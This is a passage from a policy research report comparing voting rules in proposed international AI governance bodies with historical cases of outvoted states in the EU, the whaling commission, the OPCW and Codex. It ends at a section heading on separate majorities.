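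If all equity counts, the result is almost the reverse. The nine founders have 67 per cent, barely above two thirds. If only they vote, the United States needs all eight others, and any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. New Zealand's voting power would then equal that of the United States, at 1 in 256, because each could block a decision but would need the other eight to pass one. The summary gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which suggests that all equity counts. A treaty would have to say so expressly.

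Countries outside the founding group would be a minority under either count. Even if governments bought all 23 points and the reserved 10 carried votes, these countries would have 33 per cent, just short of the share needed to block the founders. Most would also have no seat on the board, which includes only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If every UN member shared in the reserved equity, even India, the most populous, would receive only about 0.9 per cent.

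Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility. The United States already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one controlled entirely by the US government or American companies. A simple majority also allows quick decisions, while the stricter rule is meant to constrain American power when it matters most. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include China, but the plan encourages China to join later. Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

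The plan also includes controls besides voting. All the founding members' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. If the technology works, decrypting the weights would require at least six founders. These controls could matter more than the voting rule if the United States tried to seize the project, but they too would belong only to founders.

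The original Intelsat had a simpler way to make a dominant member find partners. According to Forethought's overview of voting structures, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which could be met without European support. If only the founders voted on the AGI project and the other eight had equal shares, the largest member would need seven partners to reach 12.5 points and five to reach 8.5. Such a rule prevents the largest member from acting alone, however large its share becomes. The United States could have built its satellite system without partners, and Forethought explains that it gave up some control for the good publicity of an international organisation.

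### Six votes in a council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a very different design. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

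*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes, in Article III, a 15-member council for the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats, and countries elected from different regions for two-year terms would fill the other ten. Each member would have one vote and none would have a veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote on a rule for its own data centres by 14 to 1.

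Most decisions need a simple majority, and two thirds of the council, or ten members, must be present for a meeting. The agency's Director-General proposes changes to technical rules, including the compute thresholds and the definition of banned research. Members try to reach consensus for 24 hours. If they fail, a majority of those present and voting decides. In a meeting of ten, six votes are enough, which is 40 per cent of the council, and abstentions could reduce the number further. Six elected states could therefore tighten the limit on every country's training runs even if all five permanent members walked out.

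The six-vote rule does not clearly apply to other decisions. An order to inspect a suspected site at short notice needs the approval of "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members, however many attend. Exemptions for uses such as medical AI need the approval of two thirds of the council. Choosing or dismissing the Director-General does too, if "two-thirds" there means two thirds of all members.

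These rules would give the six members who face a fixed bloc of nine more influence than their voting record would suggest. The six could not win a simple-majority vote, but they could block the appointment of a Director-General or the grant of an exemption, since each requires ten votes. They could also prevent the council from meeting if they all stayed away, because the other nine would lack a quorum. A minority of five could neither block these decisions nor prevent a meeting. The draft bars vetoes by single states but, perhaps unintentionally, gives an effective veto to any six members willing to boycott the council.

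The default also affects which side needs a majority. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of 15, stopping one would take 12 votes, so four worried states could secure an inspection that the other 11 opposed. Under the draft AI treaty, the worried states would need eight votes. This gives a minority that opposes an inspection more protection than the Convention's rule does, but makes it harder for a minority to obtain one. Individual inspectors would need the inspected state's approval, and a state could face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year, although a majority of the council could raise that limit.

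All treaty members would meet in a separate conference, which elects the council and sets overall policy. Each member has one vote, and a majority of members makes a quorum. Article III sets no voting threshold for the conference. If it used a simple majority and all 193 UN members had joined, 49 states could pass a decision in a meeting with the quorum of 97. That majority could also fill the elected council seats with its allies, subject to the rules on regional balance, so a minority in the conference might also be a minority in the council.

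A persistent minority would find it very hard to change these voting rules. Article XIV of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires an amendment for any change to the voting procedures, and any treaty member can defeat an amendment by voting against it. This prevents the majority from making the rules worse for the minority, but it also lets any state that benefits from the rules stop the minority from getting better ones.

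The draft's preamble calls for urgent action because its writers believe everyone's survival is at stake, and a 24-hour limit on the search for consensus fits that urgency. They say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and offer the text only as an illustration. Still, the lack of a veto is a large political risk. Of the five permanent members, at least the United States and China could seriously weaken the ban by staying out, and neither has shown much interest in letting six other states limit its AI industry.

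### Two vetoes and no other votes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a similar ban with almost the opposite voting rule. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the danger of superintelligence. Their council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. It takes new decisions by consensus. A technical body handles daily work such as tracking chips, and each council member can veto that body's decisions.

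In a council of two, each member has a Banzhaf score of one half, because it decides the result whenever the other votes yes. In a council of five that needed consensus, each member would score only 1 in 16, even though the others could not outvote it. Coleman's measure of the power to block a decision would give every member 100 per cent under consensus, whatever the size of the council.

Countries outside the council would have no vote. If every other UN member joined the agreement, two states would govern the other 191. The council could invite countries of its choice to take part in its debates. Any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. One inspector's refusal could stop a university project in Brazil, even if the project satisfied the Brazilian government and every neighbouring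 country.

Scher and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for their proposal. They think no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests. They want changes to require agreement from only a few parties, so that the rules can adapt quickly, and they let the technical body act fast, subject to the vetoes. They leave the council's later membership to negotiation. They compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, although that board is far larger and can decide by vote.

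A veto protects whoever prefers the default, and here the default is a strict ban. If Washington wanted to raise the limit on training, Beijing could block the change. But Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce what once took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. So a member that wanted looser rules would only have to veto every reduction in the threshold and wait. The Director-General could impose an urgent reduction, but it would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

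Under the draft, the council also approves challenge inspections, and the article on its powers does not bar a member from voting on an inspection of its own site. The United States and China would therefore depend heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other, a practice the agreement encourages. A smaller state that suspected either of them would have no vote and, in most cases, no comparable intelligence.

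### Votes that chips could enforce

In the other proposals, a state that lost a vote could still disobey and face the consequences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers AI chips that would enforce the result. Each chip would contain a secure processor that limits what the chip can do and accepts new rules only with the right digital signatures. If a state that depended on these chips lost a vote, the next required update could block a type of computation.

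Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of deciding who signs. In a system of required approvers, each change must be signed by every member of a small group, probably major states or blocs. In a *k*-of-*n* system, a change needs *k* of the *n* available votes, and some states may have more votes than others.

With required approvers, new rules would need real agreement about the risks and could not easily serve one group's political aims. Under *k*-of-*n* voting, a coalition could slow down a kind of chip that mainly one country uses, or press a leading developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore bargain for enough votes to block changes, which would make them required approvers in practice, so Aarne and Petrie focus on the required-approver system. They accept that consensus is slower and that the most risk-tolerant approver determines how much risk everyone else bears.

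They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, since this could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Governments might agree to such a rule if they were unsure enough about which of them it would be used against. They were more likely to be unsure before anyone knew who would lead in AI. Today the United States and China would have little doubt about who its targets would be.

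Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to block a change alone, but a strict count gives *n* − *k* + 1. If opponents hold *b* votes, supporters can gather at most *n* − *b*, and the change fails only if that is less than the quota, *k*. With 15 votes and a quota of ten, five opponents leave ten supporters and the change passes, so a blocking minority, meaning a group with enough votes to keep a proposal below its quota, needs six. Under unanimity, *k* equals *n*, so the formula *n* − *k* would let a state with no votes block everything.

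A single vote can decide whether a minority has any protection. In Forethought's project, the non-founders could hold at most 33 of the 100 points. With a quota of 67, they would need 34 points to block a decision, one more than *n* − *k*, because 33 opposing points would still leave the 67 needed to pass it.

The chips also need a rule for when approvers cannot agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules should expire after a period such as three months, so that users cannot avoid updates. But if the chips shut down when the rules expired, one approver could demand almost anything in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority of approvers, extend the existing rules, while new rules would still need unanimous approval. With only three approvers, two could refuse an extension to put pressure on the third. One alternative is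 a permanent set of basic permissions that no vote could remove. They compare this to a bill of rights, but expect it to be hard to build into early chips.

Smaller states could share one approver's signature and block any new rule by withholding it, but they would first have to decide how to use it. If 60 states did so by simple majority, 31 could use the group's veto against the wishes of the other 29, and the group would have the same problem of a persistent minority.

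### A seat is not a share of power

Some newer plans focus on who takes part. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues scored AI institutions on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. China's proposed WAICO received one point out of five, and its members signed a founding agreement the following month. In November, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) called for developing countries to participate substantively in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards. According to the paper, these countries often carry heavy compliance costs but have hardly any effect on decisions, while some major countries can dominate an agenda or abandon it.

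If countries voted in fixed blocs, giving developing countries more seats would reduce this imbalance only once they held a majority. In a 15-member council with simple majorities, developing countries that always voted together would win no contested votes with five, six or seven seats. With eight they would win them all, and the rich countries would become the persistent minority. A group with nearly half the seats therefore has good reason to push for one more, and the other group has equally good reason to refuse.

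Participation before the vote may be easier to share. In the proposed Superintelligence Agency, for example, the council votes on technical changes that the Director-General has written. A country that helped draft them could get an exemption for small research projects into the text, even if it later lost every vote. The Banzhaf measure would not include this influence.

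## What have states done when international bodies kept outvoting them?

Outvoted governments have obeyed, refused, gone to court, found a legal way around the decision, or left the organisation. Some of the best-known examples come from the European Union, whaling, chemical weapons and food standards. These subjects are relevant to frontier AI, though very different from it, because a majority acted on something that at least some of the outvoted governments considered their own business, as an AI body would if it halted a training run.

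### Defeats in the Council of the European Union

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member governments make decisions that normally bind every member, including those that voted against. Most proposals need a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population (Ehin 2025, *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*). At least 15 states must therefore vote in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

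Any thirteen states can therefore block a proposal, however small they are, and so can a group of four or more with over 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has 18.7 per cent and France 15.1 per cent (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024, *The State of Consensus in the EU*). The two countries, together with the Czech Republic (2.4 per cent) and Estonia (0.3 per cent), would have 36.5 per cent, enough to block. Without Germany or France, the Czech Republic and Estonia would need a much larger coalition.

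Von Ondarza and Stürzer also collected more than 1,300 public votes held between the end of 2009, when the current treaty took effect, and September 2023. In almost 83 per cent of them, no state voted against, although a qualified majority would have been enough. Ministers seem reluctant to override a large group even when they have enough votes to do so, and four or more states are rarely outvoted together. This restraint probably protects minorities more than the formal rule does, but outvoted states have no right to demand it.

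Some members lost votes far more often than others. Britain lost 167, or 16 per cent of those held while it was a member, and France lost five in the whole period. Until it left in 2020, Britain lost almost three times as often as Austria, which had the second-highest rate. After that, Hungary lost most often, and Poland and Bulgaria also lost more often than most.

Britain lost votes more often than any other EU member and was the one that left, but this is weak evidence that losing votes drove it out. It avoided defeat in 84 per cent of votes. Its government may also have opposed more proposals because the EU was becoming unpopular at home, in which case the defeats were partly a result of the dispute that led to its departure. *EU Council* (2026), by the monitoring firm EUmatrix, attributes some of the disagreement before 2020 to Britain's position in the run-up to its referendum. Britain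 lost 46 per cent of votes on institutional questions, which concern how the EU itself should work. Many of its objections were to the organisation as much as to any policy, like the American objections to a UN role in AI.

Von Ondarza and Stürzer conclude that the Council has no structural minority, meaning a state or group that regularly loses across several policy areas. That test would miss a state that loses only on the subject it cares about most, which for Hungary is asylum. Their count of public votes gives only limited support for calling Hungary a persistent minority even on asylum, because Hungary and Poland were outvoted together just three times on justice and home affairs between Brexit and September 2023. But the count may leave out the Council's most divisive decision on asylum, because the Council classed it as non-legislative.

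### The relocation of asylum seekers

On 22 September 2015 the Council of the EU decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states over two years. According to its *Draft minutes* (2015), the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against and Finland abstained. The four opponents had about 9 per cent of the EU's population, far too little to block the plan.

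They objected to the procedure as well as the policy. The Czech government complained that it had sent the Council's presidency its reservations and received no reply. It accepted that the treaty allowed a majority vote, but argued that a decision of this importance needed consensus for all the EU's nations to regard it as legitimate. Slovakia and Romania objected to compulsory quotas. Finland was willing to take about 2,400 people and abstained only because it wanted governments to agree on the numbers separately.

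The losers did not react alike. OSW (2015), a research institute in Warsaw, reported the next day that the Czech Republic and Romania would abide by the decision, while Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, refused to accept it and planned to go to court. The results differed from some of these announcements. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, published the numbers up to the end of 2017, which also include people who moved under a smaller voluntary scheme:

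| State | Vote in 2015 | Allocation | People relocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Against | 4,180 | 728 | 17% |
| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 | 2% |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 | 0.4% |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 | 0% |
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | 1,981 | 95% |
| Germany | For | 27,536 | 10,265 | 37% |
| Spain | For | 9,323 | 1,328 | 14% |
| Austria | For | 1,953 | 17 | 1% |
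| Poland | For | 6,182 | 0 | 0% |

How a state voted did not reliably predict whether it complied. Romania voted against the relocation plan but took a larger share of its allocation than Spain, which voted for it. Poland also voted for the plan, as AGI's *EU greenlights divisive plan to relocate 120,000 refugees* (2015) confirms, but it elected a new government the following month and then took nobody, so its defiance cannot have been a reaction to losing the vote.

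The percentages also make governments look less cooperative than they were. Arrivals in Greece fell by 96 per cent after the EU's deal with Turkey, and most people reaching Italy did not qualify for relocation. The European Commission (2017) therefore said that far fewer people needed places than governments had expected. It named only the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland as breaking their obligations. Slovakia avoided legal action after taking 16 people.

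Slovakia and Hungary challenged the decision, but in *Slovakia and Hungary v Council* (2017) the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed their case and held that the scheme was proportionate. The Commission then sued the three states that had refused, and in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020) the Court ruled that all three had broken EU law. Poland and Hungary had argued that they were protecting public order and internal security. The Court answered that a government could turn away an individual if it had specific evidence that the person was dangerous, but could not use security in general as a reason to ignore the whole scheme. It also held that the Czech Republic could not use its own judgment that the scheme did not work as a reason to stop taking part.

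The Commission won, but the scheme had ended two and a half years earlier. Under EU procedure, the Commission could ask for fines only if the three states then ignored the judgment, and they no longer had a scheme to carry out. The ruling established that a lost vote had bound them, but none of the people they had refused were relocated as a result.

In 2024 the EU adopted a different system. Each year governments set up a pool of help for the countries under most pressure, and each contributor can take in asylum seekers, give money or offer other support such as equipment. Hungary and Slovakia still gave nothing to the first pool, for 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission had not punished either country by June. Governments that contributed mostly preferred to give money. Only 1,283 people were due to move in 2026, although the rules set a minimum of 30,000 a year, according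 to Antena 3's *Câți migranți a primit România prin Pactul Uniunii Europene pentru migrație*.

Both holdouts offered support in December 2026, when home affairs ministers reached the political agreement announced in the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026). Hungary pledged support worth €9.96 million for 2027 and Slovakia €5.9 million, and neither offer included taking asylum seekers, according to 444's *Közel tízmillió euró értékű segítséget ajánlott fel Magyarország az EU migrációs alapjába* (2026). Hungary had a new government by then, while Slovakia still opposed the details of the pool. A Slovak official told reporters that the method of calculating contributions was wrong and that the Council's own lawyers had objected to the procedure, according to Infostart's *Fúrja Szlovákia a migrációs szolidaritási alap kialakítását* (2026).

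Letting states choose how to contribute probably made cooperation easier, since a government that has promised its voters to accept no asylum seekers can still pay for equipment in Cyprus. But this flexibility also meant that the countries with the most arrivals, which had voted with the majority, got less help than the rules had set out. If each relocation counts as €20,000, the pledges for 2027 came to about €371 million, or 62 per cent of the €600 million target. Six states had full or partial exemptions, which explains some of the shortfall.

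### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission sets whaling rules under a 1946 treaty. Each member has one vote, and a change to the rules needs three quarters of the votes cast for or against. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes to pass. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against it.

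Under the treaty, a member that objects to a new rule within 90 days is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and has remained a member. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan had the same legal right as Norway to keep its objection, but withdrew it after the United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters.

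Japan then relied on another part of the treaty, which lets governments license the killing of whales for scientific research. It hunted in the Antarctic on this basis from 1987 and sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the treaty. Japan stopped for a season, then started a smaller programme.

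Meanwhile Japan repeatedly asked the Commission for a small commercial quota for its coastal villages and was refused each time. Its side did win a vote in 2006, when members declared by 33 to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, and lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes.

Until 1982, whaling states were protected by the requirement that conservationists win three quarters of the votes to stop the hunt. Once conservationists reached that majority, the ban became the default, and the same requirement let anti-whaling states keep it with little more than a quarter of the votes. It also made new protections hard for them to pass. In 2018 their proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed despite winning 61 per cent of the vote, 39 to 25.

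Both sides of the whaling dispute tried to bring in new members who would vote with them. The International Whaling Commission grew from fewer than 40 members in 1982 to 89 by 2018, and many of its members had no whaling industry. Critics accused Japan of using development aid to recruit small states, and anti-whaling governments encouraged their own allies to join. An AI body that gave every new member a full vote would encourage the same tactic, and a state that could offer chips might find it easier than Japan did.

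In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission create a committee on sustainable whaling and make it easier to change the catch rules. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. In December Japan announced that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Japan had remained a member for 37 years after the commission adopted its moratorium on commercial whaling.

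Leaving was only a partial victory for Japan. It could no longer rely on the whaling treaty's exception for research, so it gave up its Antarctic hunt, for which its last research programme had allowed 333 minke whales a year. The whaling commission lost a member, but anti-whaling states got an end to Japanese whaling in the Southern Ocean, which decades of votes had failed to achieve. A similar outcome is harder to imagine if a state left an AI body to train a dangerous model, since it would have no reason to limit the model's effects to its own territory.

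### Blame for chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its members, none of which has a veto, try to reach consensus on questions of substance. If they fail, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours, after which a proposal passes if two thirds of the votes cast for or against it are in favour.

The OPCW's lack of a veto became important in Syria. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks there until November 2017, when Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Britain and its allies took the question to a special session of the OPCW's members in June 2018. They won by 82 votes to 24, with 71 needed, against opponents that included Russia, China, Iran and Syria.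 The OPCW then set up its own team to identify the attackers.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the majority had gone beyond what the treaty allowed. Such complaints are common in many organisations, but the outvoted states had some grounds for this one. They had joined a body that established whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and a vote had extended its work to identifying the users. The majority could answer that a ban has little effect if nobody may name those who break it.

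The same minority lost again and again:

| Date | Decision | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Identify those responsible for attacks in Syria | 82–24 |
| November 2018 | Adopt a budget that paid for this work | 99–27 |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office | 87–15 |
| November 2023 | Call for limits on supplying Syria with chemicals and equipment | 69–10 |

The falling number of opponents makes the majority look stronger than it was. Abstentions rose from 34 in 2021 to 45 in 2023. The last decision won 87 per cent of the votes that counted, but only about a third of the OPCW's 193 members voted for it. Many governments apparently wanted neither to defend Syria nor to join the campaign against it. Because abstentions don't count, a committed group can act without the support of these governments.

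Russia refused to recognise the team's work but stayed in the organisation. In November 2023 it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council, so it lost influence over matters unrelated to Syria. Syria would not let the investigators in, so they worked from outside the country, using witnesses, samples, satellite images and other records. In 2020 they published their first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Later reports blamed Syrian forces for other attacks and Islamic State for one.

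The OPCW could do all this because it needed only budget contributions from the outvoted states. It could not force Syria to give up hidden weapons or hand over a suspect. Syria's cooperation improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successors invited inspectors to return.

Russia's decision to remain is easier to explain than Japan's decision to leave. Membership still gave it information and a platform, and abandoning a ban on chemical weapons would have looked like an admission that it wanted them. Staying also did it little harm, because it could ignore the findings. Its continued membership is therefore not evidence that Russia regarded the decisions as legitimate.

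### Two narrow votes on meat

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. Its members try to agree by consensus, but they can adopt a standard by a simple majority of votes cast. The standards are voluntary, and for three decades a government that disliked one could ignore it.

In 1991 members voted 27 to 12 against setting safe limits for growth hormones in beef. The European Community had banned the hormones, while the United States and Canada considered them harmless. In July 1995 members voted again and adopted the limits by 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions.

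The World Trade Organization opened between the two votes. Under its agreement on food safety, a country whose food rules conform to Codex standards is presumed to comply with the agreement, while a country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. Codex standards, which were advisory in 1991, could now help decide a trade dispute.

The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO, where the first panel treated the narrow margin of the Codex vote as irrelevant. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges gave governments more freedom to depart from Codex standards than the panel had allowed, but ruled that the EU had not based its ban on a proper assessment of the risks. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO let the United States impose extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, and Canada on about C$11 million. A 2009 settlement with the United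 States gave hormone-free beef better access to the European market and left the ban in place.

The EU thus paid to keep its law rather than accept the decision. As a rich market, it could afford to do so for years, but a poor exporter facing the same tariffs might have changed its law.

In July 2012 members voted again and adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The vote was 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, so one changed vote would have made it a tie. The EU and China opposed the limits and kept their bans, and Russia soon began requiring proof that imported meat was free of the drug. Large American meat companies later stopped using it on pigs because they wanted to sell pork to China, so the Chinese market affected them more than the standard did.

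Codex voted by secret ballot, so no one can trace every losing member from one vote to the next. The EU, however, declared its opposition both times and lost again in 2023. That year, members adopted limits for another growth promoter, zilpaterol, after years of argument about whether to vote on it. On growth promoters, the EU looks like a persistent minority, though it also helps write most Codex standards and accepts many of them without difficulty.

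The tiny margins by which these standards passed mattered more to governments without a strong view than to the EU. When nearly half the members opposed a standard, those governments had little reason to think that the science was settled. The EU had banned hormones long before the 1995 vote, and a defeat by 50 votes would not have changed its consumers' minds.

### Do people accept decisions that go against them?

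Psychologists and political scientists have studied this question much more thoroughly for individuals than for governments. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in 1996, many of them from workplaces, and found that a fair procedure affects people's reactions most when the outcome is bad for them. For example, someone who is refused a pay rise usually cares how the manager decided, but may not have cared if they had received it.

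This suggests that fair treatment should help a body keep the support of outvoted members, but the benefit may be small. In 2019 the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues reported experiments, some with imagined decisions and some with real ones. Participants were more willing to accept a decision if they thought the procedure was fair, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. Esaiasson and his colleagues concluded that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by changing their procedures.

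The two findings are compatible, because fairness can matter more to losers than to winners and still matter less than losing. Neither is strong evidence about persistent minorities, since experiments of this kind usually involve one decision. After a tenth defeat, a participant might begin to doubt that the procedure was ever fair, and it would then stop making defeat easier to accept.

Surveys of voters are more relevant to the problem. In 1997 Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared eleven European democracies and found that people whose party had lost were less satisfied with democracy than people whose party was in government. The gap was smaller in countries that shared power more widely. Winners in those countries were also less satisfied, so sharing power seemed to shift some satisfaction from winners to losers. *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book by Anderson and four colleagues,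 adds evidence that repeated defeats do more damage than a single one. But countries that share power differ in many other ways, so a survey cannot establish that power sharing caused the smaller gap.

International organisations have received less attention. Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about seven such organisations, including the EU and the Security Council. Information about procedures and about results both changed how legitimate participants considered an organisation, and they responded to whether it was democratic, effective and fair. However, the participants had not been on the losing side of a decision, and most had probably never followed a vote in any of these bodies.

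The closest thing to evidence about governments is *Who performs better?*, a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein in which delegates rated their organisations' legitimacy and problem-solving. According to Forethought's summary, problem-solving ratings were higher where members deliberated and lower where they decided by consensus. Deliberation is also listed among the features associated with higher perceived legitimacy, but consensus is not.

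If this is right, a minority might gain more from real discussion than from a rule that everyone must agree, and discussion would burden the organisation less. The survey alone cannot firmly establish this. Delegates may describe the discussions as thoughtful because they already like the organisation. Their ratings were also general, and a government that has just lost on its most important issue might answer very differently.

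Even a delegate who accepts a defeat may not be able to make their state comply. A minister who votes in Brussels may think the procedure fair, but the parliament at home may still refuse to pay. A new government may reject what its predecessor supported, as Poland's did in 2015. Researchers can randomly assign students, but not states, to win or lose a vote, so much of the evidence on governments comes from histories of particular disputes.

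### Who complied, and who did not

The size of the majority does not explain the difference. The relocation plan had only four opponents, and three of them barely complied or refused. The ractopamine standard passed by two votes, and its opponents ignored it too. Norway rejected a decision that won 78 per cent of the votes. Supermajorities did little to persuade states with strong objections in these cases, though they may convince undecided members that a rule has broad support.

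What the decision required of the losing states seems to matter more. An organisation can carry out a decision with its own staff despite a great deal of defiance, but it needs some cooperation when the decision depends on the losing state's police, courts or money. The OPCW could publish an investigation while Russia denounced it and Syria kept its borders closed, but the EU could not house an asylum seeker in Hungary without Hungarian officials.

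How much a state stood to lose by disobeying also mattered. Japan gave up a valid legal objection when its fishing fleet was at risk, while the EU was rich enough to absorb American tariffs. Hungary and Slovakia stayed in the EU because they benefited from it in many other ways, and for years they could refuse relocation without losing those benefits. None of this depends on whether a state thought the majority had a right to decide, so a body that looked only at compliance might assume a weak state consented when it was only afraid.

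Several states changed their positions when their governments changed. Poland became defiant under a new government, Hungary became more cooperative under a new one, and Syria changed its position only after its regime collapsed. An organisation that can wait a few years may therefore find that a persistent minority is less persistent than it looked, but waiting helps little if the dispute is about a model that a company will finish training in three months.

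These four cases are famous because something went wrong, and few historians study quiet compliance, so the cases make defiance look more common than it is. Britain presumably applied many of the laws behind its 167 defeats in the Council with little fuss, but the four cases include none of these. Four cases are also too few to separate the causes. Japan's case differed from Russia's in the voting rules, the country's allies, the subject and what the country stood to lose by leaving, and any of these might explain why only one of the two countries left.

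The distinction between decisions that need the outvoted state's help and those that don't still applies to AI, because it rests more on how enforcement works than on the number of cases. If an AI body outvoted a state with a frontier developer, it could publish what it knew about a model or ask chip-producing members to stop deliveries without that state's agreement. But it would need the state's own authorities to stop a training run in a data centre that already had its chips, unless the chips themselves could enforce the order.

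## Can vetoes, concurrent majorities and opt-outs protect a minority without stopping action?

An AI body that cannot make an outvoted state comply could instead let that state block a decision or exempt itself from it. A high quota or a veto lets a minority block a decision. A concurrent majority rule lets any one of several groups block it. An opt-out lets a member declare that a decision taken by vote does not bind it, while the others go ahead. With any of these protections, the body will either decide less often or bind fewer states when it does.

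### The price of a higher quota

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the trade-off in 1962 in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows what the group will vote on. The more people have to agree, the less she expects to lose from decisions that go against her, and under unanimity she expects to lose nothing. But agreement takes more time and effort as the quota rises. The increase is steep near unanimity, where each member can hold out for most of the gains. At lower quotas, the others can turn to someone less demanding. She should choose the quota that minimizes the sum of her expected losses and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

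Suppose a council has 15 members, and each favours a measure with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others:

| Votes needed | Chance that the measure passes | Chance that it passes if a given member opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.0005 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten cuts an opponent's risk of defeat by more than half, but it halves the number of measures that pass. Requiring unanimity would block nearly every measure, even though the average member favours them.

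The best quota depends on how much each side stands to gain or lose. If every supporter gains one unit and every opponent loses one, a measure does more good than harm once eight of the 15 members support it, so simple majority is the right rule. If every opponent loses three units, a measure needs 12 supporters, because with 11 the supporters would gain 11 units and the four opponents would lose 12. Buchanan and Tullock therefore see nothing special about simple majority. They expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property or rights, and lower quotas for ordinary public services. Some towns, for example, require near-consensus among the neighbours before an owner can put land to a new use.

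Eric Posner and Alan Sykes apply similar reasoning to states. According to Forethought, they call the losses of outvoted members "exploitation costs" and treat differences between members as a separate influence on the voting rule. They predict that similar states will choose lower voting thresholds because they have less to fear from one another.

A single quota protects minorities poorly when measures affect some members much more than others. Suppose that three of the 15 states have frontier developers, and that a halt to training would harm each of them by ten units and benefit each of the other 12 by one. With a quota of 12, the halt could pass, although it would do 30 units of harm for 12 of good. A quota of 13 would let the three states stop it, but would also let any other three members stop measures that hardly affected them. Posner and Sykes consider all the main voting systems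 unsatisfactory. They mostly blame the difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and protective, and put less blame on the great powers.

International bodies also have a reason for high voting thresholds that national parliaments lack. In the model in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision, so unanimity is often the best rule. The argument would be weaker for an AI body that could enforce its decisions through chips.

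Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning applies poorly to persistent minorities. It assumes that a person accepts a voting rule because she expects to win sometimes and lose sometimes. They concede that their analysis has little relevance where people can predict permanent coalitions and one coalition already dominates. In a council where nine of the 15 members always vote together, raising the quota from eight to nine changes nothing, while raising it to ten stops every measure that the other six oppose. No quota in between would let the six win some of the time, although the table might suggest otherwise.

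### Separate majorities for ozone and the seabed

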